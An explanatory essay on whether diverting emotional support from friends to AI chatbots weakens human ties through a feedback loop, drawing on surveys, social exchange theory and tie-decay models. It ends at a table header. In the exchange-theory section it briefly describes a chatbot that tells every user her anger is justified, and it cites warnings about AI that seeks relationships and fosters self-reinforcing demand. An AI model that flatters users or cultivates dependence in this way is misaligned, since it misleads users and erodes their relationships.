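# When People Seek Emotional Support from AI Instead of Each Other: Effects on Human Support Networks

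## The suspected feedback loop and the steps for testing it

In the last few years, many people have begun taking their worries to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as to one another. Much of the debate concerns the user, who may feel better or may grow lonelier and more dependent. But the habit may also affect the people around the user. If asking for and giving help sustains relationships, each request that goes to a chatbot may weaken a relationship and leave two people with less support, which may lead them to turn to chatbots more often. This would create a feedback loop that could also harm people who never use chatbots.

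### The loop, link by link

Support means comfort, understanding or personal advice, and support-seeking means turning to someone or something for it. A tie is a relationship between two people through which support can pass. One can picture a tie's strength as a number that rises with each supportive contact and falls between contacts at the decay rate, α.

Suppose two friends, Mira and Jonas, ring each other when something goes wrong. After a bad week at work, Mira tells a chatbot about it instead of ringing Jonas, as she would have done a few years ago. The chatbot gives a kind and sensible answer, so she sees no reason left to ring him. Jonas misses a chance to help, and also a sign that Mira trusts him with her problems. Their calls used to involve reciprocity, meaning that each returned the other's help, at once or much later, without agreed terms. When Jonas's father falls ill in the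 spring, Jonas has heard little from Mira for months and feels less free to ring her. He turns to someone else, a chatbot or nobody, and the friendship weakens further. Each of them now has one fewer person to turn to, and is a little more likely to take the next worry to AI.

Any step in this story could be wrong. Mira might tell Jonas about the bad week a few days later anyway. Their friendship might depend on football and shared meals, and hardly at all on talking about troubles. Ties might fade so slowly that one missed call a month makes no difference.

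Displacement is AI use that replaces contact with people. Complementary use adds to that contact or leads to more of it, as when a chatbot helps Mira find the words for a hard conversation with her sister. Spillover is an effect of one person's AI use on people who did not choose it. Jonas's losses before he uses a chatbot himself are spillover, the part of the loop that studies of users alone cannot measure.

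### The claim and the rival account

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue most directly, in *Living with AI Companions*, that using these companions can affect the people around the user. They followed users of Character.AI, a site where people talk with invented characters, for about a year. In discussing their results, they reason that because human relationships are reciprocal, a user who gives time and attention to an AI companion instead of a partner or friend also takes company and support away from that person. They call this a second-order effect. Time spent with an AI companion, unlike time spent on a phone call, doesn't require another person.

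If many users do this, the losses could add up across a community. Zhang and colleagues draw on the political scientist Robert Putnam, whose book *Bowling Alone* (2000) argued that taking part in social life sustains social capital, meaning the networks between people and the reciprocity and trust that go with them. By this argument, a wide shift of attention from people to AI companions would weaken social capital. Zhang and colleagues offer this as a possibility and did not test it, since they questioned users but not their friends. They also leave open what determines whether an AI companion adds to a user's support or comes with a retreat from people.

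Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that sharing emotions and seeking support are among the main ways in which relationships form, deepen and last, so people who turn to AI more often may invest less in each other. They also describe path dependence, in which a good experience with AI leads users to expect more of it and so to bring it later requests. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) suspect a similar effect in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, warning of "self-reinforcing cycles of demand" for AI that seeks a relationship with its user. Either effect could increase AI use without weakening any friendship, so finding one would not show that the suspected loop, which runs through weakened ties, exists.

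On the rival account, AI displaces little human support, because most of what people tell a chatbot they would otherwise have told nobody. People may need support at two in the morning, or just after a quarrel with the person they would normally call, and Shi and colleagues themselves note that human support is often missing at such moments. Some people have no one at all. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a poll by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. One respondent wrote of living in isolation because of ill health and relying on AI for company, and another of having no friends. Overall, 39% had told AI things that they would not tell other people. Asked which they would rather talk with, 59% chose friends and family, 11% chose AI and 27% valued both about equally. The poll also found that 53% turn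 to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, which seems more like preparation for contact than a substitute for it.

The tables in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) divide the same poll's respondents by how sociable they are. In the least sociable group, 39% had used AI to discuss their feelings and 29% had used it when lonely, compared with 30% and 15% in the most sociable group. Gap-filling explains this pattern well, but so does the loop, in which people who take their troubles to AI end up with less company. A single poll cannot show whether the AI use or the low sociability came first.

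A study of people in greater distress shows how hard it is to separate the two accounts. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. Most were already in clinical care, so a lack of professionals was not the main reason for using AI. The most common reason was that they did not want to burden others. Someone who fears being a burden usually has a particular person in mind. If she would have told no one without the chatbot, she has gained some comfort and her relationships have lost nothing. But if she would eventually have called her brother, the chatbot has replaced that call. People's reasons for using AI do not show what they would have done without it.

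### How many people seek support from AI

Published figures on seeking emotional support from AI range from 3% to nearly half, largely because they count different things. The broadest measure is whether a person ever does it. For the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative panel of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half of adults use chatbots, and one in ten adults uses them for emotional support or advice. That share falls with age, from 20% among adults under 30 to 13% from 30 to 49, 4% from 50 to 64 and 2% from 65 up (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

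Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center reports a headline figure nearly three times as high, classifying 27% of American adults online as "AI companion users". But its definition covers anyone who used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment, which 66% of the group chose. Only 38% of the group had asked for personal advice and 32% had discussed their feelings, or about 10% and 9% of adults online. The two American polls therefore agree on roughly one adult in ten when they count the same purposes.

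The share looks larger among AI users alone. Pew's figures work out to about one chatbot user in five. Shi and colleagues cite a national survey in which about a quarter of users had turned to AI for emotional support, and *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had done so.

Far fewer people use AI for emotional support weekly than have tried it. Kirk and colleagues surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 British adults before an experiment with AI conversations. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The 33% is probably too high, because the wording is broader than Pew's and people who sign up for a month of talking with AI may be more likely than most to have tried it already. Among those who had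 used AI this way, 68% had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and only 5% a product made for companionship. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that 20.2% of its sample had tried a companion platform such as Replika or Character.AI at least once, and that 44% of those, about 9% of the whole sample, used one at least weekly. The two surveys disagree about how common companion products are, but both put weekly use below one in ten British adults.

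Young people use chatbots for emotional support more than adults do, but survey estimates for them vary even more. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) reports nationally representative data showing that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use chatbots for emotional support or advice. In an Ipsos BVA poll of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, and 68% found it easy to talk about their problems with friends (Insurance Journal, *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows*, 2026). Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that 33% of them had used AI as a companion, while about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Gallup's researchers warn that their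 data cannot establish whether AI companionship supplements or replaces human relationships.

Personal conversations also make up a small share of chatbot use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude are "affective", a category that includes emotional support, advice and companionship. Shi and colleagues give about 3% for both ChatGPT and Claude. These are shares of all chatbot use, most of which is work and factual questions, so they don't show that the effect on friendships is tiny. The loop depends on the diversion share p, the fraction of a person's support-seeking that goes to AI instead of people. Someone who seeks support ten times a month and twice turns to a chatbot instead of a friend has a p of 20%, even if she also asks it 300 questions about spreadsheets that month.

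None of the surveys above measures p. *사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026) reports a Korean poll that comes closer. It asked 1,110 young jobseekers whom they turn to first when something worries them, and 31% named a friend, 26% generative AI, 18% family and 13% a romantic partner. A recruitment site ran the poll, so its respondents don't represent young Koreans in general. The poll also doesn't show whom the 26% turned to before AI.

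Opinion polls can't supply the missing number. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 69% expected AI to weaken the bonds between people a lot or somewhat. Yet few of the adults Gottfried and colleagues surveyed think chatbots affect their own relationships either way. Both results are consistent with the feedback loop existing or not. People whose friends have stopped asking them for advice may not notice, and those who do have no particular reason to blame a chatbot.

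### The feedback gain

Whether the loop matters depends less on how many people start to use AI for support than on how strongly each round of diversion causes the next. The feedback gain, g, is the further diversion that one unit of diversion causes by weakening ties. Suppose a free and pleasant new chatbot moves 2 of every 100 support requests from people to AI, so that p rises by 2 percentage points. With g = 0.2, the weaker ties push another 0.4 points across, those push another 0.08, and so on. In general a first shift s grows to

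s + gs + g²s + g³s + … = s/(1 − g), as long as g lies between 0 and 1.

For g = 0.2 the total is 2/0.8 = 2.5 points, so the loop adds only half a point. For g = 0.8 the total is 2/0.2 = 10 points, five times the first shift. Near 1, small changes in g have a large effect on the total, and g = 0.9 gives 20 points. When g reaches 1, every round is as large as the one before and the sum has no limit. This is a tipping point, a level beyond which a change continues without any further push. In a real population the growth would still end somewhere, because p cannot pass 100% and people with few ties left to lose may stop changing.

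The gain can also be negative. If AI use is mostly complementary, so that people who talk to AI then talk more to their friends, ties grow stronger and some requests for support go back to friends. With g = −0.25, the initial 2 points shrink to 1.6.

Each round of the loop takes time, because a tie does not fade the day after a missed call. A study that ended after the first round would record a 2-point shift whether g was 0.2 or 0.8, so it could not distinguish slight amplification from a fivefold change. With g = 0.8, three further rounds would bring the total to only about 5.9 of the eventual 10 points.

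### The order of the test

Since g is roughly the product of the links, one link of zero strength makes the whole gain zero, so it makes sense to test the links before the loop. The first to test is the mechanism, that is, whether asking for and giving help sustains a relationship or whether ties depend mainly on other things. The second is decay, because the rate at which ties weaken without contact determines both how much harm a missed call does and how long a study must run to detect it. The third is diversion, which requires evidence the surveys lack on what people would have done without AI.

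Someone who turns to AI for emotional support instead of a friend may still see that friend as often as before and talk about other things. The next step is therefore to measure contact between people, preferably in experiments that randomly assign AI use. Testing for spillover to users' friends and relatives requires data on them too, including those who do not use AI.

Researchers can build an agent-based model, a simulation of many individuals who follow simple rules, only after these steps. They can then use the measured rates of asking, helping and fading in the model to calculate g and find out whether the population has a tipping point. The last step is to test the model's prediction in a trial with whole groups of people who know each other, such as schools or student residences. If the loop is real, members who get no AI should also lose support when their friends get it.

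## How asking for help and giving it sustain a relationship

The suspected loop starts from the idea that people keep a relationship alive by asking each other for help and giving it. The theory behind this idea is mostly exchange theory, which sociologists and social psychologists developed from the late 1950s. It treats dealings between people as a trade in things they value, including comfort, advice and respect. Its founders wrote decades before chatbots, so any prediction about AI is an inference from their work. Mira, who used to ring Jonas about her work worries but has begun taking them to a chatbot, is a useful test case.

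### Favours without a price

In *Social Behavior as Exchange*, Homans (1958) proposed that people trade approval and prestige much as they trade material goods. Those who receive a lot come under pressure to give a lot, and over time the exchanges tend towards balance. The value of a good falls as a person gets more of it. If a chatbot has satisfied Mira's need to talk by eight, a call to Jonas at nine is worth less to her, even if she likes him better than the chatbot.

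Homans took his main example from the sociologist Peter Blau, who had studied sixteen agents in a federal law-enforcement agency. Agents were supposed to take questions about their cases to the supervisor, but they feared that this would lower their ratings, so they asked one another. Blau described each consultation as a trade. In return for a better report, the asker admitted that his colleague knew more, and the colleague gained prestige but lost working time. "It's flattering, I suppose, if you feel that others come to you," one agent told Blau. One or two able agents refused to help, and their colleagues did not like them much and seldom talked to them.

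Each further question hurt the asker's confidence, and each further interruption burdened the expert more and flattered him less. Most agents therefore consulted the experts sparingly and paired off with colleagues of about their own ability. These colleagues gave worse advice, but the agents could help them in return, and the partners liked each other as well as helping each other.

If the agents in that office had had a chatbot, they could have asked it for help without losing standing or interrupting anyone. The experts would have lost little from getting fewer requests, because they already had more than they wanted. The pairs of equals would have lost more, because helping each other had brought them together. If friends resemble these agents, taking a problem to a chatbot instead of a friend does little harm to someone in whom everyone confides, and more to someone people rarely ask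 for help.

In *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, Blau (1964) distinguished social exchange from economic exchange by the obligations each creates. The buyer and seller of a house agree on every payment at the time of sale. Someone who gives a dinner party expects some return but cannot bargain over its form or timing. Since nobody can enforce the return, the host has to trust the guests. Trust grows slowly, as people risk small favours, see them returned and move on to larger ones. Blau noted that people disapprove of repaying a favour too promptly, because haste suggests an unwillingness to stay in someone's debt.

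The American sociologist Alvin Gouldner argued in 1960 that every society has a norm of reciprocity, which at minimum requires people to help those who have helped them, and not to injure them. Gouldner thought that outstanding obligations contribute as much to social stability as fulfilled ones. Until a favour is returned, the giver would lose by ending the relationship, and the recipient would feel wrong ending it. Some customs deliberately keep an obligation open. In one form of gift exchange in Pakistan, a hostess gives her departing wedding guests sweets to return what they once gave her, then adds a few more, which they will owe her.

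Mira has stopped accepting new favours from Jonas. Blau would expect him to trust her less if she refused to return one, but she has not done that. Help from a chatbot leaves her owing nobody a favour, which is probably part of its appeal to people who, like many in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, do not want to burden others. But she and Jonas then owe each other fewer favours, and so have fewer reasons to call.

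Blau and Gouldner disagreed about why people repay favours. Blau thought people do so mainly to keep receiving help, and that the norm of reciprocity reinforces this tendency but does not create it. Gouldner held that the norm also binds people who have internalised it, whatever they stand to gain. Suppose Jonas's father falls ill after Mira has stopped needing advice from Jonas. By Blau's reasoning she has less cause to help him than before, but by Gouldner's she still owes him for every bad week he talked her through. If Gouldner is right, obligations from past favours can sustain an old friendship for some time after requests go to AI instead. A new friendship has fewer such obligations to sustain it.

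Blau also sorted benefits by how far their value depends on the person who supplies them. A share in a company is worth the same whichever broker sells it, whereas support from a loved one means something only because it comes from that person. Advice lies in between. Its quality matters whoever gives it, yet people would often rather ask a friendly colleague than a greater expert they hardly know. A chatbot can therefore replace Jonas's advice about a difficult manager more easily than it can replace having him on her side. Blau also argued that approval loses its worth if the giver approves of good and poor decisions alike, or does so only to please. A chatbot that assures every user that her anger is justified gives this kind of approval, although she may not notice.

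### What an alternative does to a friendship

The part of exchange theory most relevant to AI is its account of alternatives. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) argued that one person's dependence on another rises with how much she wants what the other can provide and falls with how easily she can get it elsewhere. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, or Pab = Dba. Emerson defined a relationship's cohesion as the average of the two people's dependence on each other.

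Suppose that Mira and Jonas depend on each other equally, at 10 on an arbitrary scale, so the cohesion of their friendship is also 10. If a chatbot that listens well lowers Mira's dependence on Jonas to 6, cohesion falls to 8, even though his dependence on her hasn't changed. Her power over him is still 10, but his power over her has dropped to 6. She might then be able to cancel a dinner with less risk than he could.

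Emerson gives a similar example. Two children have only each other to play with until a third moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The child with two playmates depends less on the old one and slowly comes to dominate him, though neither may understand why. Emerson considered such imbalances unstable and derived four ways balance can return. In Jonas's case, he could come to care less about talking things over. He could find other people, or a chatbot, to talk to. He could make the friendship worth more to Mira, for instance by showing how much he values her. Or Mira could lose her alternative, as she might if their friends agreed to tell one another about their troubles first.

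These responses lead to different outcomes. If Jonas also turns to a chatbot and his dependence falls to 6, the friendship is balanced again, but its cohesion is now 6. This is the suspected loop in Emerson's terms. If Jonas instead puts more into the friendship, Mira's dependence climbs back towards 10 and some of the diverted requests return. Emerson wrote that only the conditions of the particular case can show which response will occur, so his theory allows either a positive or a negative feedback gain.

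In Emerson's example, the neglected child can also make friends with the new playmate, and then every child has two companions. But Jonas gains no human tie when he starts using the chatbot.

In 1959, the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley distinguished two standards by which people judge a relationship. The comparison level is what a person has come to expect, and it determines whether she is satisfied. The comparison level for alternatives is the best she could get elsewhere, and it determines whether she stays. Suppose a talk with Jonas is worth 7 points to Mira after subtracting the trouble of arranging it, and she expects about 5 from such talks. Her best alternative used to be keeping quiet, worth 3, but now it is a chatbot, worth 6. She is as satisfied with Jonas as before, because the talk still exceeds her expectations by 2 points. But the advantage of calling him has shrunk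 from 4 points to 1, which may not be enough on a busy evening. If she also comes to expect the chatbot's patience from her friends, as in the path dependence that Shi and colleagues describe, her comparison level rises and her satisfaction falls too. Trials of AI advice can test whether this happens.

The psychologist Caryl Rusbult built on this work in the investment model, which can be written as

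commitment = satisfaction − alternatives + investments.

Investments are whatever a person has put into a relationship and would lose if it ended, such as shared friends and memories. Rusbult, Martz and Agnew (1998) developed a questionnaire that measures commitment and three sources of dependence: satisfaction, investments and the quality of alternatives. Many studies have since tested the model. Across 202 independent samples with 50,427 participants, commitment correlated with satisfaction at 0.65, with investments at 0.53 and with the quality of alternatives at −0.43.

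These correlations support Emerson's view that good alternatives go with weaker attachment, but they suggest that a chatbot would have only a small effect. Most of the research concerns couples, whose alternatives are other partners or single life and could replace the whole relationship. A chatbot that hears Mira's work worries replaces only one part of a friendship. If it raised the quality of her alternatives by a quarter of a standard deviation, a correlation of −0.43 would correspond to about a tenth of a standard deviation less commitment. Even that estimate may be too high, because some of the correlation probably arises because committed people judge their alternatives harshly.

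Jonas may lose more than Mira. If he enjoyed her calls, the friendship now satisfies him less, and satisfaction is the factor most closely linked to commitment. Under the model, old friendships should also hold up better than new ones. Each worry that Mira confides is an investment, and ten years of confidences remain when the calls stop, while a two-month-old friendship has had little time to build them up.

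### Why risky help builds more trust

If asking for help sustains a relationship, the risk in asking may be part of the reason. Blau and other early theorists argued that people can show they are trustworthy only when no agreement guarantees a return. Molm, Takahashi and Peterson (2000), in *Risk and trust in social exchange*, tested this in the laboratory by comparing two forms of exchange. In negotiated exchange, two people bargain until they reach a binding agreement on who gives what. In reciprocal exchange, each does something for the other without knowing whether or when they will get something back. Reciprocal exchange produced more trust and a stronger emotional commitment to the partner. Signs that a partner was trustworthy also had a greater effect in reciprocal exchange.

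Two further experiments tested whether risk explains the difference. Nonbinding agreements, which add risk to negotiation, produced as much trust as reciprocal exchange only when the partner was almost perfectly reliable. Even then, trust from reciprocal exchange depended more on feeling and was more resilient.

When Mira tells Jonas that she has made a serious mistake at work, he could judge her, repeat the story or change the subject. If he does none of these, she has a reason to trust him that she could not have gained from a pleasant lunch. If she goes to a chatbot instead, she may get equally good advice, but she doesn't find out how Jonas would have responded.

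Molm, Collett and Schaefer (2006), in *Conflict and Fairness in Social Exchange*, looked at why bargaining makes partners seem unfair. They randomly assigned 40 students to one of four conditions, one with negotiated exchange and three with reciprocal exchange that increasingly resembled it. The students' partners were computer simulations that gave them the worse end of the exchange. As reciprocal exchange came to resemble bargaining, students became more aware of conflict and judged the exchange less fair. But in all three reciprocal conditions, students kept dealing with an unfair partner far more often than students who negotiated.

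Their reasoning about omissions also applies to a friend who goes quiet. In negotiation, a bad offer is plainly deliberate. In reciprocal exchange, inequality often comes from something a person fails to do, and the reason may be unclear. A friend who calls less often may be losing interest or just busy with someone else. Jonas is therefore unlikely to resent Mira's silence. This avoids a quarrel, but it also gives neither of them an obvious occasion to repair the friendship.

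Another experiment suggests that Emerson's shift in power may be smaller among friends than the numbers above imply. In *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, Molm, Peterson and Takahashi (1999) predicted that people with alternative partners would use their advantage less in reciprocal exchange than in bargaining, and their results partly supported this.

Edward Lawler, also a sociologist, drew the opposite conclusion about cohesion. In his affect theory of exchange, people grow attached when they share responsibility for a result, so negotiation should bind them more closely than separate favours because it requires them to act jointly. Evidence from family life partly supports both theories. *Building a Life Together* (Collett and Avelis, 2011) found that couples who exchanged help without explicit bargaining were happier than those who negotiated the division of housework. But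 the couples who did best also saw supporting a family as a highly interdependent task. By analogy, two friends who work out a problem together may gain more than two who take turns listening. A friend is also more likely to notice if the other starts working through problems with a chatbot instead.

The laboratory participants exchanged rewards under controlled conditions and did not confide in each other. The 2006 experiment also had only ten students in each condition. The experiments are good evidence that giving without a guarantee of return builds trust between strangers, but they cannot show how much trust two old friends lose when one of them asks for less help.

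### Help that comes back from someone else

Jonas may not need Mira to return his help if somebody else does. In generalized exchange, a person gives to one member of a group and receives from another, as when a new mother gets advice from a neighbour and years later advises a younger colleague. Simpson, Harrell and colleagues (2017) note in *Roots of reciprocity* that social scientists often study support as generalized exchange, and they describe two processes that sustain it. People who receive help may go on to help a third person, or people known for helping others may receive help in turn. The system is vulnerable because anyone can receive help without giving any.

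Molm and co-workers found in experiments that generalized exchange produced the most solidarity, followed by direct reciprocal exchange and then negotiated exchange. Field research on giving and trading found that generalized exchange produces stronger identification with the group than direct exchange only when members benefit enough from it. At low levels of benefit, both produce similarly weak identification. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2012), describing this research and its lessons for online communities such as Freecycle and Craigslist, concludes that generalized exchange needs a critical mass of contributions before generosity begins to sustain itself.

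In some offices, people talk over bad days with whoever is at the coffee machine. If a few of them turn to a chatbot instead, the rest can still find a listener. If most do, newcomers may never see anyone ask for support, and the custom may lapse, as it can in market models of reciprocity. A person can then lose support even though none of her own friends uses AI. AI support may also benefit other people, for instance if a user who feels calmer after a chat is more patient with a colleague. Gratitude to a helper is one reason people go on to help others, but it is an open question whether people feel grateful enough to a chatbot to do the same.

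### What the helper loses

Blau's flattered agent gained from being asked for help, but studies of support often count only what the receiver gains. In a study published in 2003, the psychologist Stephanie Brown and colleagues followed 423 older married couples for five years. Those who gave practical help to friends, relatives and neighbours, or emotional support to their spouse, were less likely to die during that time. Receiving support did not lower the risk once the researchers took giving into account. They adjusted for age, health and personality, but people who can drive a neighbour to the shops may be healthier in ways that a questionnaire misses. The help to friends was practical, such as errands and housework, so we can infer little from it about what Jonas loses when he no longer hears about Mira's manager.

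People seem to be uncomfortable both when they give more support than they receive and when they receive more than they give. Karen Rook found in 1987 that older widows with either imbalance tended to be lonelier. Bram Buunk and Karin Prins reported a similar pattern in 1998 among students and their best friends. Both studies are correlational, and lonely people may be more inclined to feel that they give or take too much.

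If the discomfort is real, it is the clearest way Mira's choice could change Jonas's. Suppose each used to bring the other ten worries a year, and Mira now takes six of hers to a chatbot. Jonas still brings ten but hears only four, so he starts to feel like the needy one and holds back three. If he takes half of those three to a chatbot and shares the rest with another friend or nobody, Mira's six diverted requests have caused 1.5 more, which adds 1.5/6 = 0.25 to the feedback gain g. If Jonas does not mind being the one who asks, this effect adds nothing. The studies of unbalanced support did not measure how much people cut back their own requests or where those requests went.

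### Close friends who keep no accounts

Margaret Clark and Judson Mills distinguished exchange relationships, in which people give benefits in return for benefits, from communal relationships, in which they give according to the other person's need. Strangers and business contacts usually have exchange relationships, while family members, partners and close friends usually have communal ones.

In a 1979 experiment, Clark and Mills had unmarried male students help an attractive woman with a task, and she either gave something in return or did not. Being repaid made the men like her more when they believed she was married, and so had little prospect of a closer relationship, but less when they believed she was single and new to the area. Clark later asked pairs to search a grid of numbers together for a joint reward. Strangers tended to choose a pen of a different colour from their partner's,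 which left a record of who had found what. Friends did this much less often. In another experiment, friends paid more attention than strangers did to a signal that their partner needed help, and less to a signal that their partner had contributed.

If Jonas is this kind of friend, he does not feel the imbalance of ten worries to four, so it no longer adds 0.25 to g. He will also help when his turn comes, whatever Mira has done lately. Clark and Mills's work provides the best theoretical reason to expect close friendships to survive a good deal of diversion to AI.

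It also suggests a different danger, that a chatbot can meet Mira's need before Jonas learns she had one. Friends can respond only to needs they know about, and people usually make their needs known by asking. If Mira doesn't ask, Jonas has nothing to respond to, and he may wrongly conclude that she is fine or that she no longer confides in him. She could easily prevent much of this loss by telling him on Saturday that she had a dreadful week and has calmed down since. He would then know what he needs to know, even though the chatbot gave the advice. On the exchange account, telling him afterwards does less good, because he has given nothing and she owes him nothing.

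Students felt lonelier when support was out of balance even with their best friend, which fits poorly with a strict version of the communal view. Close friends may ignore small imbalances from week to week but still notice when one of them has done all the confiding for a year. Buunk and Prins also treated concern with reciprocity as a trait that varies between people, so the same shift toward seeking support from AI could affect two equally close friendships differently.

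### Confiding in people who are not close

So far Mira's alternative to the chatbot has been a good friend, but the sociologist Mario Small has shown that people often confide in others they are not close to. In his survey of 2,000 American adults, about 45% of the people respondents discussed important matters with were not personally important to them. For *Someone To Talk To* (2017), he followed graduate students through a stressful first year. They often took their worries to acquaintances, partly because acquaintances were around when a problem was on their minds and partly because some had been through the same thing. The students sometimes avoided confiding in people they loved because those relationships came with expectations, or because they did not want to worry them.

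Small's findings weaken the case for the loop among close friends. If Mira would otherwise have told a colleague, Jonas loses nothing when she tells a chatbot instead. Her closest friends may never have heard most of the worries she now takes to AI. People confide in acquaintances partly because they are at hand when a worry arises and because telling them does not put a valued relationship at risk. Both are also true of a chatbot, though it lacks shared experience, such as having worked for the same manager. Chatbots may therefore mostly replace requests to weak ties.

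In Blau's account of how trust grows, most relationships begin with small exchanges. A colleague who hears about one bad meeting may later hear about a divorce, and some colleagues become close friends in this way. Losing a single weak tie matters little, because confiding in a near-stranger creates only a small obligation and someone else is usually available. But if early confidences go to AI, existing friendships may look healthy for years while fewer new ones form to replace those that end through moves, quarrels and deaths.

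According to these theories, then, the ties most at risk are those past the first conversation but not yet secure, such as colleagues who trade advice as equals and new friends who have little history and few other reasons to meet. A chatbot can supply much of what keeps these people in touch, and they lack the investments and communal habits that protect an old friendship. Relatives, partners and friends with a shared routine should lose least. If Mira and Jonas have known each other since school and play football every Thursday, their friendship will probably suffer little if she doesn't call him about her manager. But if they met at work six months ago and became friends by complaining about that manager, those calls may be most of the friendship.

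## How fast ties weaken when contact falls

If Mira takes some of her worries to a chatbot, the harm to her friendship with Jonas depends on how much and how quickly a tie weakens when two people talk less. Network scientists estimate both with a simple formula. In surveys and phone records, ties weaken over weeks to years, depending on what the researchers counted. In the same data, people also repair and replace ties, which the formula leaves out.

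### The tie-decay formula

Ahmad, Porter and Beguerisse-Díaz (2018), in *Tie-Decay Temporal Networks in Continuous Time and Eigenvector-Based Centralities*, give tie strength an exact form. Every interaction, such as a call or a visit, adds 1 to it. Between interactions it falls exponentially at the decay rate α, so it loses the same fraction each month. If two people were in touch at times τ₁, τ₂ and so on, their tie at a later time t has the strength

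b(t) = e^(−α(t − τ₁)) + e^(−α(t − τ₂)) + …

with one term for every past contact.

The half-life is the time in which a tie without contact loses half its strength, and it equals ln 2/α. A half-life of six months means an α of about 0.116 a month. At that rate, a tie without contact keeps 89% of its strength after one month and 25% after a year.

Suppose Mira and Jonas speak four times a month, and each call adds 1 point to the strength of their tie. Each month the tie also loses a fraction α = 0.116 of its strength. Its strength levels off when the monthly loss equals the monthly gain, which happens at the contact rate c divided by α, or 4/0.116 ≈ 34.5. If they speak 20% less often, 3.2 times a month, it levels off at about 27.6, which is also 20% lower.

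The parameter α determines only how long that fall takes, not how large it is. With a six-month half-life, the tie is 10% weaker after six months and 15% weaker after a year. With a four-year half-life, it is only about 3% weaker after a year. Over a four-week experiment, the tie would weaken by 2% in the first case and 0.3% in the second, and both changes would probably be too small to detect.

A diversion share of 20% can reduce contact by less than 20%. If half of Mira and Jonas's calls are about troubles, and both take 20% of those troubles to AI instead, they speak 10% less often.

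The formula also assumes that contacts add up. Zuo and Porter (2020), in *Models of Continuous-Time Networks with Tie Decay, Diffusion, and Convection*, compare it with an older model in which each contact resets the strength to 1, however many came before. For contacts at random times, their results give a long-run average strength of c/α in the adding model and c/(c + α) in the resetting one. In the resetting model, with a six-month half-life, two friends who speak weekly and cut back by 20% would weaken their tie by less than 1%, because they still speak often enough to keep it near its maximum. Two people who speak twice a year and cut back by 20% would weaken theirs by about 9%. If friendships follow the resetting model, shifting a little contact to AI would barely weaken ties between friends who speak often, and most of the harm would fall on people who seldom speak.

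The loss does not have to be exponential either. Porter suggests in *Nonlinearity + Networks* (2019) that strong ties may realistically decay more slowly than weak ones. The sociologist Ronald Burt measured women graduates' attachment to their business school by how many of the people close to them had also studied there. In *Attachment, decay, and social network*, he reports that attachment fell in a straight line to about half its initial level after twenty years, whereas an exponential curve would have dropped fastest at the start. Using α in a simulation therefore also means choosing a curve. *How fast do we forget our past social interactions?* introduces exponential, linear and one-step curves for analysing records of contact, and warns that choosing the wrong one in advance can bias the results.

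### Rates measured in phone records and surveys

The largest study of tie loss found the fastest rate. *Predictors of short-term decay of cell phone contacts* (Raeder, Lizardo and colleagues, 2011) used the call records of 4.8 million customers of a phone company outside the United States. In 16.6 million cases, one customer called another during a four-week period in 2008. In 43% of those cases, the caller did not call that person again in the next four weeks. If ties really ended at that rate, half would be gone in about five weeks.

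Much of this silence probably comes from people calling at irregular intervals. Someone who rings a friend once every four weeks on average, at random times, will make no call in 37% of four-week periods even if the friendship hasn't changed. The median caller in these data had rung the other person only twice. The researchers also left out text messages and had no record of visits.

The same records do show which ties are fragile. If someone had called another person more than three times in the first four weeks, the chance of another call in the next four was 86%. That chance was 91% if the last call was recent and 67% if it was not. With three calls or fewer, it was 41%, and lower still if the other person had not called back. The number of calls was the best predictor of whether contact continued, and carried nearly twice as much information as the date of the last call. This favours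 the adding model over the resetting one, although recency clearly matters too.

Burt's best-known evidence comes from bankers in a large organisation who, once a year for four years, named the colleagues with whom they had frequent and substantial business contact. New ties ended sooner than old ones, and ties between people with shared acquaintances lasted longer. In a 2002 analysis, Burt reported that about nine in ten bridges (ties between otherwise separate groups) were gone a year later. But a banker stops naming a colleague when a joint project ends, even if they still like each other. Later research by a team from MIT, Purdue and SJTU, described in *Social bridges are more stable than you thought*, found that ties between different communities remain stable over time.

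In *Managing Relationship Decay*, Roberts and Dunbar (2015) measured feelings as well as contact. They recruited 30 pupils in their last year at school in one English city and surveyed them three times over 18 months, as they moved on to university or work. The 25 who finished the study listed 1,291 relatives and friends and rated how close they felt to each from 1 to 10. They also named an inner layer of people they would ask for help in a crisis or whose death would devastate them. Of the 142 friends in that layer at the start, 49% were still in it at the end, compared with 70% of the 145 relatives.

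For adults, the best evidence is a Dutch panel that the sociologist Gerald Mollenhorst and colleagues analysed. Live Science reports that he surveyed 1,007 people aged 18 to 65 and interviewed 604 of them again seven years later. Only about 30% of the people they had discussed personal matters with, or who had helped them with practical jobs, still had the same role. But 48% were still in the network, and the networks had stayed about the same size. Utrecht University's *Friendship* puts turnover at about 70% of friends in seven years, but adds that many of these friends are not lost. A former confidant may become someone they only go out with.

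The table converts each result into the half-life that would follow if ties ended at a constant rate.

| Source | What had to continue | Period | Share that continued | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
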